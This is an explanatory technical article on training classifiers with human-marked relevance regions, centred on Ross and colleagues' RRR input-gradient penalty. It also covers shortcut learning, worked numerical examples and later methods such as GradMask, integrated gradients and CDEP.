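# Training models to use human-marked regions: right for the right reasons (RRR), CIDG and their limits

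## Shortcuts, human marks and input gradients

Explanation-guided learning is a family of methods for training a machine-learning model on labelled examples in which a person has also marked the part that matters, for instance by drawing a box around the bird in a photograph. The training procedure uses these marks to discourage the model from relying on anything else. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) introduced the method now called RRR, which adds a penalty during training when small changes in regions marked irrelevant would alter the model's output. *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (Chang, Adam and Goldenberg, 2021) introduced CIDG, which uses the marks to make new training images and does not itself constrain gradients.

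Both methods address models that predict well for a reason that will not hold outside the training data.

### An accurate model with a dangerous rule

In the mid-1990s, a project funded by Cost-Effective HealthCare tried using machine learning to help decide which pneumonia patients a hospital should admit and which could recover at home. The models estimated each patient's probability of dying. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so guessing gives 0.5. The project nevertheless chose logistic regression for use with real patients.

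The researchers were put off by a rule that a more readable learning system had extracted from one of the datasets: pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent asthmatic patients home, even though their lower death rate was due to intensive care.

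Nobody had seen the rule inside the neural networks, but the researchers inferred that the networks must have learned it too. They knew several ways to fix this, such as deleting the asthma feature, but worried more about rules that nobody had spotted, perhaps a similar one for pregnant women.

Ross and colleagues use this case to motivate RRR, but they describe the model as predicting hospital readmission. The asthma rule in the original concerns death, and readmission is the subject of a separate case study by Caruana and colleagues.

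### Why the training data do not settle the rule

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) also uses the word for a decision rule based on such a feature, and collects many examples. One network recognised cows on grass but failed when they appeared elsewhere. Another detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and relied heavily on that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. A person could mark the token as irrelevant by drawing a box around it.

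The usual check on a trained model is a held-out test set, a random portion of the same data that the model did not see in training. This check cannot reveal a shortcut, because the shortcut also works on the test set.

Ross and colleagues built a small dataset of images measuring five by five pixels, with each pixel in one of four colours. In one class, the four corner pixels share a colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all differ; in the other class, neither condition holds. A network can therefore reach full accuracy by checking only the corners or only the top row, and adding more images of this kind would not make either rule less accurate. Networks trained in the ordinary way consistently relied on the corners. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-row rule may be harder to learn, since three pixels can all differ in 24 ways while four corners can match in only four.

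In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models with equally good held-out results. They trained models for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predicting clinical risk from health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed within each field. The models performed equally well on held-out data but performed differently on tests designed to probe what they had learned.

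The asthma rule, as D'Amour and colleagues note, is a different kind of failure, because the most accurate model on the hospital's own records has to use the misleading association. If two rules predict held-out data equally well, using human marks to train the model towards one of them need not lower its held-out accuracy. But if the shortcut carries information that the other features lack, giving it up will lower the held-out score, which may be a sign that the training worked.

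Waterbirds, an image benchmark common in this literature, lies between those cases. Its makers pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds so that most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. Lee, Payani and Chau (2024), in *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations*, report that the training set has 1,057 waterbirds on water, 3,498 landbirds on land, 56 waterbirds on land and 184 landbirds on water. A rule based only on the background classifies 4,555 of these 4,795 images correctly, or 95%. The other 240 images contradict the rule, but a model can lower its loss considerably before it has to classify them correctly.

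In the test set that Lee and colleagues used, half of each kind of bird appears on each background, so the background rule is right only 50% of the time. Test data like this, in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label, is called a shifted test set, and papers call accuracy on it out-of-distribution accuracy. In their experiments, an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, averaged 72% accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background and 28% on the worst of them. Ordinary training minimises error on data like the training data, and this objective does not determine performance on data drawn from a different distribution, as *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) sets out formally.

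### Gradients, saliency maps and masks

Human marks supply information that the labels lack. A model with three features is enough to show how. Let $x_1$ be 1 if a bird has webbed feet, $x_2$ be 1 if it has a long bill, and $x_3$ be 1 if the background is water; otherwise each is 0. The model computes a score for the class "waterbird":

$$z = x_1 + x_2 + 4x_3 - 3$$

This raw score is a logit. A classifier produces one logit per class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so the results are positive and add up to 1. If the landbird logit is fixed at 0 and the waterbird logit is $z$, the probability of "waterbird" is $e^z/(e^z+1)$. A web-footed, long-billed bird on water has a waterbird logit of 3 and a probability of 0.95. The same bird on land has a logit of −1 and a probability of 0.27, so the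 model classifies it as a landbird. The target logit is the logit of the true class, here "waterbird".

The input gradient is the derivative of a model output with respect to each input feature. It shows how a very small change in each feature would alter that output. For the waterbird logit, the gradient is (1, 1, 4), so the logit is four times as sensitive to the background as to the feet.

If the background in the training data is water exactly when the bird has webbed feet, a model with the logit $5x_1 + x_2 - 3$ gives every training example the same score as the model above, and so has the same training loss. We call this new model the bird model and the earlier one the background model. On a shifted test set, the bird model is still right, while the background model gets every bird on an unexpected background wrong. Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights, would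 favour the background model, for which that sum is 18, compared with 26 for the bird model.

A relevance mask $m$ breaks the tie. It is a human annotation with 1 for each input feature that matters to the label and 0 elsewhere. In this example, $m = (1, 1, 0)$. The marked region is the part of the input where the mask is 1. In a photograph, these are the pixels inside a box or an outline. Ross and colleagues define their mask $A$ the other way round, with 1 for irrelevant features, so here $A = (0, 0, 1)$.

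A saliency map gives each input feature a score meant to show its importance to the prediction. The simplest version uses the size of the input gradient, which is (1, 1, 4) for the background model and (5, 1, 0) for the bird model. The marked region contains one third of the background model's saliency and all of the bird model's. A saliency penalty is a term added to the training loss that grows when the map is large outside the marked region. If the term is the squared gradient outside that region, the penalty is 16 for the background model and 0 for the bird model.

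This works perfectly in a linear model, because the gradient is the same at every input and, together with a constant, fully defines the model. In a neural network, the gradient varies between inputs and describes the model's behavior only near each one. It also depends on which output is differentiated. For the background model, the gradient of the *probability* is the logit gradient multiplied by $p(1-p)$. For the long-billed bird on water, where $p$ is 0.95, this shrinks (1, 1, 4) to about (0.05, 0.05, 0.18), although the model relies on the background just as much. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that input gradients can be too small to be informative for points far from the decision boundary.

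Masks also have the limit that they can mark a feature as irrelevant but can't correct the direction of its effect. In the pneumonia case, asthma is relevant to a patient's risk, but the model had its direction wrong. Caruana and colleagues describe two repairs to a readable model, removing the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma *raises* the risk. Marking asthma as irrelevant corresponds to removing it. Ross and colleagues leave annotating whether a feature should count for or against a class to future work.

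Many papers call the saliency map the model's "attention". Lee and colleagues, for example, write of guiding model attention, and the maps they guide come from Grad-CAM, a saliency method for image networks that combines a late layer's activations with gradients. In this usage, "attention" does not mean the attention layers of a transformer, which compute how much the representation of one word or image patch draws on the others. The main exception is work on text, where, according to the survey of earlier work in *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025), the attention vector is a natural source of feature scores and several methods train it directly.

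### Three questions about a trained model

A natural check after training a model with human marks is to see whether its saliency maps now fall on the bird. This check measures map alignment, which is the agreement between the map and the marks. Faithfulness is a separate property: how well the map describes what the model's prediction depends on. Neither property establishes whether the model stays accurate when the shortcut no longer predicts the label, which can only be tested on a shifted test set.

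Three pupils take a reading exam in which they answer questions about a passage and underline the sentences that support each answer. The first copies her answers from a stolen key, then underlines the sentences she thinks the teacher would expect. Her underlining matches the teacher's marks, but it doesn't show how she got her answers and won't help her when the school changes the questions. The second uses the same key but writes "I remembered it was C" beside each answer. His notes are entirely faithful to how he got his answers, but they match none of the teacher's marks, and he also fails the new exam. The third reads and understands the passage, so he passes both exams, although he underlines carelessly and his underlining is the worst in the class.

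In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn against merging the first two questions. They call an explanation plausible when it convinces people and faithful when it accurately reflects the model's reasoning. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce ones that sound right whatever the underlying classifier does. (Many papers use "plausibility" more narrowly, for map alignment, and "fidelity" for faithfulness.) They also argue that a test of faithfulness should not use human judgements or labels, because these record what the model *should* do. If they are right, even a carefully drawn relevance mask cannot measure faithfulness.

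A badly aligned map is therefore ambiguous, because the model might be using a shortcut or the map might describe a sound model poorly. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) includes an image classifier and an agent operating a graphical interface that both succeed at their tasks while their maps depart from the evidence people specified. A map can also accurately describe a model that uses a shortcut. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) trained classifiers on images with a coloured square in one corner that revealed the label. They observed that an uncorrected model's maps can be highly faithful precisely because they point at the square.

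Dembinsky and colleagues' benchmark measures alignment, faithfulness and robustness separately on the same trained models. For alignment, they compute the share of saliency that falls on the object. For faithfulness, they alter the features that the saliency map ranks highest and check whether the output changes early and strongly. For robustness, they test on images in which the shortcut occurs at random. They also check reliance more directly by comparing accuracy on images that show only the object with accuracy on images that show only the shortcut. They found that a gain on one measure did not reliably predict gains on the others.

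Ross and colleagues' original argument for RRR is that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, constraining them to match expert knowledge should bring the behaviour closer to that knowledge too. A saliency penalty directly constrains only the saliency map. The behaviour will change with it only if the map remains faithful after training has pushed it towards the marked region. The model can then stay accurate only if that region contains enough information to identify the label.

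## How RRR penalises gradients in regions marked irrelevant

RRR joins two older ideas: penalising a network's input gradients, and asking annotators to mark the evidence for each label.

### Precursors

In *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* (1992), Drucker and Le Cun reasoned that a network should do better on new data if small changes to an input do not change its output. They added a term to the training loss that depends on the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. Their method uses no human marks and treats every input feature alike.

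The marks come from work on text. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, had people highlight the phrases that made a film review positive or negative. They called these phrases rationales. From each training review they made several contrast documents, each with one highlighted phrase deleted, and they trained a linear classifier to be less sure of the label once the phrase was gone. If $x$ is the vector of words in the original review, $v$ the vector for the contrast document, $y$ the label (1 or −1) and $w$ the classifier's weights, the constraint is

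$$y\, w \cdot (x - v) \ge \mu,$$

where $\mu$ is the desired margin. Training may violate the constraint at a cost, which allows for poor highlighting. At the largest training size, the rationales raised accuracy on 200 held-out reviews from 88.5% to 92.2%. Highlighting roughly doubled the annotation time for three of the four annotators, while the fourth took more than four times as long.

In a linear classifier the weights are also the input gradient, so this constraint in effect sets a minimum for the gradient on the highlighted words. RRR instead limits the gradient on features that a person has marked irrelevant, and it works for any differentiable model.

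### The three-part loss

Ross and colleagues train the model to minimise

$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{reasons}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{decay}}.$$

The three terms, for "right answers", "right reasons" and weight decay, are

$$L_{\text{answers}} = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}, \qquad L_{\text{reasons}} = \sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\left(\frac{\partial s_n}{\partial x_{nd}}\right)^{2}, \qquad L_{\text{decay}} = \sum_i\theta_i^2,$$

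with $s_n = \sum_k \log\hat y_{nk}$.

There are $N$ training examples with $D$ features each, and $K$ classes. Feature $d$ of example $n$ is $x_{nd}$. The label $y_{nk}$ is 1 if example $n$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, $\hat y_{nk}$ is the model's predicted probability for class $k$, and the $\theta_i$ are the model's weights.

The "right answers" term is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. It sums the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each example's true class. An example adds about 0.11 to the sum if that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 if it is 0.1.

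The "right reasons" term is the saliency penalty. The entry $A_{nd}$ is 1 if someone has marked feature $d$ of example $n$ as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, so the sum includes only marked features. For each one, the term squares the derivative of $s_n$ with respect to that feature, where $s_n$ is the sum of the model's log probabilities over all classes. The coefficient $\lambda_1$ weights this penalty relative to the cross-entropy, and $\lambda_2$ sets the strength of weight decay.

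If nobody has annotated an example, its row of $A$ is all zeros and the example contributes only to the cross-entropy. A dataset can therefore mix a few annotated examples with many unannotated ones. If $A$ is 1 everywhere, the penalty discourages sensitivity to every feature. Ross (2018) notes in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* that this comes close to Drucker and Le Cun's method, provided the penalty uses the log probability of one class instead of the sum over all classes.

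Ross and colleagues penalised the gradients of the log probabilities because this worked best in practice. Summing over the classes gave slightly more stable results than using only the predicted class. They suggest this may be because the predicted class changes abruptly at the decision boundary. They did not try penalising the gradient for a particular class, but a later method, GradMask, penalises the gradient of the target logit.

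### A worked example with two classes

Suppose a classifier's landbird logit is always 0 and its waterbird logit goes up by 2 when the background is water. An annotator has marked the background as irrelevant. Let $p$ be the classifier's probability of "waterbird".

The two log probabilities are $\log p$ and $\log(1-p)$. Their derivatives with respect to the waterbird logit are $1-p$ and $-p$, which add up to $1-2p$. The logit changes by 2 for each unit of the background feature, so the gradient that RRR penalises is

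$$2(1-2p).$$

The gradient of the probability itself is $2p(1-p)$. The table compares them for several values of $p$.

| Probability of "waterbird" | Gradient of the logit | Gradient of the probability | Gradient in RRR's penalty | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.42 | −0.8 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.18 | −1.6 | 2.56 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.02 | −1.96 | 3.84 |

The model relies on the background equally in every row, since the logit's gradient is always 2. The penalty is 2.56 at $p = 0.9$ but zero at $p = 0.5$, even though replacing the water with land would lower the probability of "waterbird" from 0.5 to 0.12.

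The slides from Ross and colleagues' conference talk help to explain the zero. Apart from its sign, the sum of the log probabilities equals $K$ times the cross-entropy between the model's prediction and a uniformly random guess. They call this quantity the "distance from total uncertainty". It is smallest when every class has the same probability, and a smooth function has zero slope at its minimum. With $K$ classes and logits $z_k$, the derivative is

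$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} (1 - K\hat y_k)\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_d},$$

which vanishes for every feature if each $\hat y_k$ is $1/K$.

The probability's gradient has the opposite weakness, since it shrinks as the model becomes more confident. At $p = 0.9$ its square is about 0.03, so a penalty on it would give this image almost no weight. A model with a reliable shortcut will be confident on most of its training images, which are the images where the penalty needs to work. This may partly explain why the log probabilities did better in practice.

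### One training step

Suppose the classifier's waterbird logit is $vx_1 + wx_3 + b$, where $x_1$ is 1 for webbed feet, $x_3$ is 1 for a water background and $b$ is a constant. The current image shows a web-footed waterbird on water, $w$ is 2, and the model gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.9. To keep the numbers simple, let $\lambda_1$ be 1 and leave out weight decay.

The model first computes its prediction, which gives a cross-entropy of 0.105. A backward pass then computes the gradient of the summed log probabilities with respect to each input feature. The mask keeps only the background feature's gradient, −1.6, and squaring it gives the penalty of 2.56.

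To update the weights, the training procedure needs the derivative of the whole loss with respect to each weight. For the cross-entropy this is ordinary backpropagation, and the result is −0.1 for both $w$ and $v$. Gradient descent moves each weight against its derivative, so cross-entropy alone would raise both weights slightly. The penalty, however, already contains a derivative with respect to the input. Differentiating it with respect to a weight means taking a derivative of a derivative. Writing $g = w(1-2p)$ for the penalised gradient, and remembering that $p$ also depends on $w$,

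$$\frac{\partial g^2}{\partial w} = 2g\left[(1-2p) - 2w\,p(1-p)\,x_3\right] = 2(-1.6)(-1.16) \approx 3.71.$$

With a learning rate of 0.1, the background weight falls from 2 to about 1.64.

The same calculation gives 1.15 for $v$, the weight on the feet, so the penalty also weakens the permitted feature. This happens because any loss of confidence brings $p$ closer to 0.5, which makes $g$ smaller. The side effect is proportional to $w^2$, so it disappears as the background weight approaches zero, and the cross-entropy can then raise $v$ again.

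The steps are the same for a deep network. Automatic differentiation records the backward pass that produced the input gradient, then runs another backward pass through that record, without having to build the full matrix of second derivatives. The technique is called double backpropagation, after Drucker and Le Cun's paper. In *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, Etmann (2019) points out that Drucker and Le Cun derived the formulas only for networks with one hidden layer, and works out rules for a much wider range of networks.

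Etmann also examines a difficulty with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network of these units is piecewise linear, so its input gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, and the penalty jumps with it. This could be a problem for gradient descent, but Etmann shows why the jumps do little harm in practice.

### Why shrink irrelevant gradients, and why softly

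A loss could instead reward large gradients in the relevant region, much as Zaidan and colleagues' constraint does. Ross and colleagues give two reasons against this. First, in many models, the gradients of relevant features should be small when an example is far from the decision boundary. For example, if a bird is obviously a waterbird, slightly altering one of its feathers should make no difference to the prediction. Second, nobody knows in advance how large the gradients of relevant features should be, whereas those of irrelevant features should be zero everywhere.

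Penalising gradients in the irrelevant region does not make the model use the relevant one. A model that gives every image the same prediction incurs no penalty. Only the cross-entropy loss stops training from producing such a model.

RRR uses a separate mask for each example. A single list of irrelevant features for the whole dataset would assume that each feature is equally important in every example, but in a nonlinear model a feature's importance can depend on the other features. In bird photographs, the bird's position also varies, so a pixel that shows water in one image may show a wing in another.

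Ross and colleagues also considered changing the irrelevant features at random and training the model to ignore the changes. This requires choosing replacements suited to each kind of data, while a gradient penalty needs none. The remaining alternative is to delete the marked features or forbid their use entirely. They reject this because human marks can be imprecise. If a box cuts off part of a bird's bill, a soft penalty still lets the model use that part when the gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty.

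Speed was another reason for choosing gradients. LIME, a popular explanation method at the time, perturbs an input many times and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions. On a laptop, LIME took 1.54 seconds to explain one prediction on a handwritten digit, while an input gradient took 0.000045 seconds. Ross and colleagues give these timings only as a rough guide, but at LIME's speed a single pass over the 60,000 training images of the standard digit dataset would take more than a day.

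### Setting the penalty weight

Developers normally choose $\lambda_1$ by training several models with different values and keeping the one with the highest accuracy on validation data, which is set aside for such choices. If the validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data, this favours the model that exploits the shortcut most, and the best value of $\lambda_1$ will often appear to be zero.

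Ross and colleagues recommend choosing $\lambda_1$ without using validation accuracy, by raising it until the penalty and the cross-entropy are roughly equal in size. In their test, the values of $\lambda_1$ that gave the highest test accuracy also made the two terms similar in size at the start of training, and being off by a factor of ten made little difference. They reason that a penalty of this size is strong enough to move training away from solutions that fit the labels but break the constraint.

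In most of their experiments this led to $\lambda_1 = 1000$, but that value does not carry over to other datasets. Storing pixel brightness from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 makes the same model's gradients 255 times smaller and the squared penalty about 65,000 times smaller.

Too large a penalty weight makes the cross-entropy negligible, and accuracy falls to the level of random guessing. This fits the worked example, where a model that always answers "50%" incurs no penalty. Ross saw a related problem in a two-dimensional test with a penalty on every feature. When the penalty far outweighed the cross-entropy, training began to set the gradients to zero where it could, usually near the edges of the training data. Penalising the second derivatives instead, which measure how sharply the function bends, avoided this. But the computation needed to calculate them exactly grows with the number of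 input features, and a typical photograph has over 150,000.

### Toy Color, Iris-Cancer and Decoy MNIST

Ross and colleagues tested RRR on datasets where they knew more than one rule would work. All experiments used a small network with two hidden layers, of 50 and 30 units, and weak weight decay ($\lambda_2 = 0.0001$).

**Toy Color** is the set of five-by-five images in which either the corners or the top row alone is enough to identify the class. Networks trained in the ordinary way always used the corners. Ross and colleagues set $A$ to 1 for the corner pixels and varied both $\lambda_1$ and the number of annotated examples. When both were large enough, the network switched to the top-row rule. The change was gradual, and over a wide range of settings the network used a mixture of the two rules.

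Switching took about 1,000 annotated examples, or 5% of the dataset, but 50 were enough if every minibatch (the small group of examples used for each weight update) included some of them. The dataset had about 20,000 images and each minibatch had 256, so with 50 annotated examples an ordinary minibatch would contain fewer than one on average, and many updates would involve no penalty.

Ross and colleagues tracked the switch by counting how many of the largest input gradients fell in the corners and in the top row across 1,000 test images. These counts are limited evidence on their own, because the penalty acts directly on those gradients. Two other facts support the conclusion: only two rules give high accuracy on this dataset, and a network that could use neither did no better than chance.

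Marks also reduced the amount of data the network needed. When Ross and colleagues penalised every pixel except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without marks. Penalising only the corners had the opposite effect on small training sets, because it left the network with the top-row rule, which seems to be harder to learn.

**Iris-Cancer** combines two classic datasets into 100 examples, each with four measurements of an iris flower and 30 features of a breast tumour. The examples are matched so that the species of iris always corresponds to the diagnosis. The network averaged 92% accuracy over 350 random training-test splits. When Ross and colleagues removed the flower measurements from the test set, the average fell to 81%, so the network had been relying on them. After they trained it with $A = 1$ on those measurements,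 accuracy was almost the same with and without them.

The fall in accuracy shows that the flower measurements mattered. The input gradients revealed the model's reliance on them, but LIME identified only one important feature in this dataset, and it came from the tumour data.

Ross and colleagues made **Decoy MNIST** by adding a grey square of four by four pixels to a randomly chosen corner of each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In the training set, the square's shade is $255 - 25y$, where $y$ is the digit, so a zero has a white square and a nine has a nearly black one. In the test set, the shades are random.

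| | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNIST | 98% | 96% |
| Decoy MNIST, no penalty | 99.6% | 55% |
| Decoy MNIST, penalty on the squares | | matches ordinary MNIST |

The unpenalised network was more accurate in training than it was on plain digits, but much less accurate in testing. Its test accuracy of 55% is still far above the 10% expected from guessing, so it must have learned something about the digits as well. Ross and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the two rules, since reading the shade of a square in a random corner isn't especially simple and recognising a digit isn't especially hard.

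Decoy MNIST and Iris-Cancer give better evidence than Toy Color that the penalty changed the model's behaviour, because both measure accuracy after the shortcut stops working. They are still easy cases. Ross and colleagues added the shortcuts themselves, the masks covered them exactly, and the remaining features were sufficient for the task. Deleting the flower measurements or painting over the corners would also have removed the shortcuts. The experiments therefore don't test whether a soft penalty works better when human marks are imprecise.

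The network was also tiny for image recognition, even by 2017 standards. Ross and colleagues say in their slides that they had already validated the approach on medium-sized convolutional networks, the usual type for images, and they list "much bigger networks" as future work. Decoy MNIST is nevertheless still a standard test. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) uses it alongside medical images and other real data.

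### Finding other explanations without marks

For cases where nobody knows what to mark, Ross and colleagues propose a procedure called find-another-explanation, which trains a series of models that each avoid the features the earlier ones used.

The procedure first trains a model normally, with $A = 0$, and computes its input gradients for the whole training set. In each example, it marks every feature whose gradient is at least a fraction $c$ of the largest one; Ross and colleagues often used 0.67, which marked 2–5% of the features. These marks become the new $A$, and the procedure trains a second model with the penalty on the marked features. It then adds marks for the second model's largest gradients to $A$, trains a third model, and so on, until accuracy drops or the gradients stop changing.

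An expert can then inspect the models and choose the one with the best reasons. The procedure cannot make this choice itself, because the marks here come from the models and do not show which features are relevant. Ross and colleagues also suggest asking people to label the examples on which the models disagree.

On Toy Color, the first model used the corners and the second used the top row. The third had noisy gradients and low accuracy, as expected if there are only two good rules. To get this result, Ross and colleagues had to raise $\lambda_1$ from 1,000 to 1,000,000 for the third model, and they admit this may make its low accuracy misleading. They give more weight to the fact that the gradients stopped changing.

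On Iris-Cancer, the first model relied heavily on the flower measurements. Later models did worse in training but better in testing, even though no one had marked those measurements as irrelevant. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition was enough to recover the accuracy of a network trained on plain digits, but by the last repetition some models had started using the grey squares again.

The results were less clear on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts, where the task was to distinguish posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. The words with the largest gradients changed between models and mostly remained sensible. Training accuracy generally stayed high, but test accuracy was unstable.

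The procedure can also fail on very simple data. In his thesis, Ross describes a problem with two features, both positive for one class and both negative for the other. Either feature alone separates the classes perfectly. But the first network learns a diagonal boundary that uses both features, so the procedure penalises every later network for using either one and never finds the two single-feature rules.

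Ross's solution is to train all the models at the same time and penalise them for having similar gradients. For $M$ models with input gradients $g_1, \dots, g_M$, the combined loss is

$$\sum_{a=1}^{M} L_a + \sum_{a<b} \frac{(g_a \cdot g_b)^2}{(g_a \cdot g_a)(g_b \cdot g_b) + \epsilon},$$

where $L_a$ is the ordinary loss of model $a$ and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The fraction is the squared cosine of the angle between two gradients. It is close to 1 when they lie along the same line and 0 when they are perpendicular. On the two-feature problem, this produced one model with a horizontal boundary and one with a vertical boundary. The user has to decide in advance how many models to train.

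### Limitations that the authors state

RRR needs a person to mark which input features are irrelevant, and Ross and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult when single features have no meaning of their own. Examples include pixels and the components of a word vector, the list of numbers that represents a word in many language models. An annotator can draw a box around a grey square to mark it as irrelevant, but can't mark lighting this way because it doesn't correspond to any set of pixels.

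Ross later tried a way around this on a small set of artificial images, each showing a white square on a plain background. In training, small squares always had dark backgrounds and large squares had light ones. An ordinary network used both cues and scored about 75% on each of two test sets where only one cue predicted the label. Ross then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it, to represent size and background brightness separately. He trained two models to differ from each other, using gradients with respect to these numbers instead of the pixels. Their accuracies on the two test sets were complementary, which suggests they learned to use different cues. Ross calls this a preliminary proof of concept, and the method required information about size and brightness to train the autoencoder.

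Ghitu and colleagues argue that RRR needs heavy weight decay to work well, because in a strongly nonlinear network the gradient can change drastically within a very short distance of a training example. Weight decay smooths the whole function, so the gradient at an example better describes the function nearby, but it also weakens the model's response to the relevant features. Ross and colleagues do not discuss this difficulty in the original paper, and they got their results with only light weight decay, on much smaller networks than those Ghitu and colleagues have in mind.

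Ross and colleagues describe input gradients as first-order explanations, which approximate the model by a straight line at each input. They accept that other methods better capture which parts of an image matter, but call gradients "necessarily faithful to the model". Gradients are faithful for very small changes to the input, but replacing a lake with a forest changes thousands of pixels by large amounts.

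## Later losses and the quality of the marks they need

RRR leaves open which saliency map to penalise, and whether the loss should only shrink the map outside the marked region or also reward saliency inside it. Researchers have since tried several options for each. These choices affect how much computation training takes and how accurate the human marks need to be. For example, a loss that rewards a model for filling a box with saliency also rewards it for using any background inside the box.

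### Which map to constrain

RRR penalises the gradient of the summed log probabilities. This gradient is zero whenever the model gives every class the same probability, however much it relies on the background. *GradMask* (2019), a method for medical scans with outlined tumours, avoids this by penalising the gradient of the target logit. In outline, its loss is

$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda\,\bigl\lVert (1-m)\odot\nabla_x z_y \bigr\rVert,$$

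where $z_y$ is the target logit and $\nabla_x z_y$ is its gradient with respect to the input features. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two vectors feature by feature, so $1-m$ removes the part of the gradient inside the marked region. The double bars give the length of what remains.

In the earlier example, the classifier's waterbird logit goes up by 2 when the background is water. On an image of a waterbird, the length in this formula is 2, however confident the classifier is.

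The softmax depends on differences between logits, so the target logit alone does not determine the prediction. In response to water, a model could lower the landbird logit by 2 instead of raising the waterbird logit by 2. Its predictions would be the same, but the penalty on images of waterbirds would be zero. The penalty would still apply on marked images of landbirds, because the landbird logit is the target there. The solution is less clear for tumours, because a healthy scan has nothing to outline.

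The experiments in *GradMask* showed less overfitting on small datasets. On some tasks, however, the network was too inaccurate to begin with for the penalty to help much, possibly because resizing the scans had eroded small tumours.

Both gradients also miss effects that have levelled off. Suppose the waterbird logit rises with the share of the background that is water, at a rate of 4 per unit, until the share reaches one half, then stays constant. In a photograph whose background is all water, the gradient is zero, although removing all the water would lower the logit by 2. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, call this problem saturation and point out that it can make RRR miss features the model uses.

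Integrated gradients, an existing saliency method, repairs this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, to the real input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_d(x) = (x_d - x'_d)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + t(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_d}\,dt.$$

In the water example, with a baseline of no water, the slope is 4 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average is 2, which is the water's contribution. In general, the scores of all features add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and for the baseline.

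Training with integrated gradients is slow because a good approximation of the integral takes between 20 and 300 gradient calculations per image, and every training step needs a new map. Hesse and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which it took thirty times as long as ordinary training.

*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) introduced expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that needs less computation. At each training step, it draws a random training example as the baseline and a random point on the line between the baseline and the input, then calculates the gradient only at that point. A single draw gives a poor estimate, but the errors should average out over many steps.

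Random baselines also help with dark features. In Decoy MNIST, the square beside a nine has a shade of 30 on a scale from 0 to 255. With a black baseline, the factor $x_d - x'_d$ is 0.12 for this square and 1 for the white square beside a zero, so the nine's square would barely show in the map. Most other training images are also black in that corner, but about a quarter have a square there, usually a lighter one. When one of these is the baseline, the factor is usually larger in magnitude.

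Hesse and colleagues found that one draw per step is not enough for expected gradients. They trained small networks on 100 records at a time from a US health survey, with a penalty that encouraged the model to rely on few features. Expected gradients needed about 32 draws per step to match their method. Based on their measurements, 32 draws would take about 130 times as much computing time as their method for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs.

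Their method changes the network instead of the map, by removing the constant term from every layer. In many common networks, this makes the output proportional to the input, so doubling every pixel value doubles each logit. The gradient is then constant along the line from a black image to the real one, so no effect can level off. The integral reduces to the input multiplied by its gradient, which takes a single backward pass. Removing the constant terms lowered the ResNet-50's top-five accuracy on ImageNet (how often the true class is among its five best guesses) from 92.6% to 91.1%. The method also fixes the baseline at zero, so the problem with dark features returns.

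Gradients and integrated gradients score features one at a time, but a background may matter through a combination of many pixels. Contextual decomposition works forward through the network and separates the contribution of a chosen group of features from that of everything else. *Interpretations are useful* (2019) uses this method in a penalty called CDEP, which can act on a whole group or on an interaction between features. Users supply the importance scores they expect, as *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (2021) explains, so an irrelevant background would have a target of zero.

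The CDEP paper reports that CDEP takes less computation than previous penalties. Hesse and colleagues add that it becomes inefficient when users want a score for each individual feature, and that it does not work with every network because it needs special rules for each type of layer.

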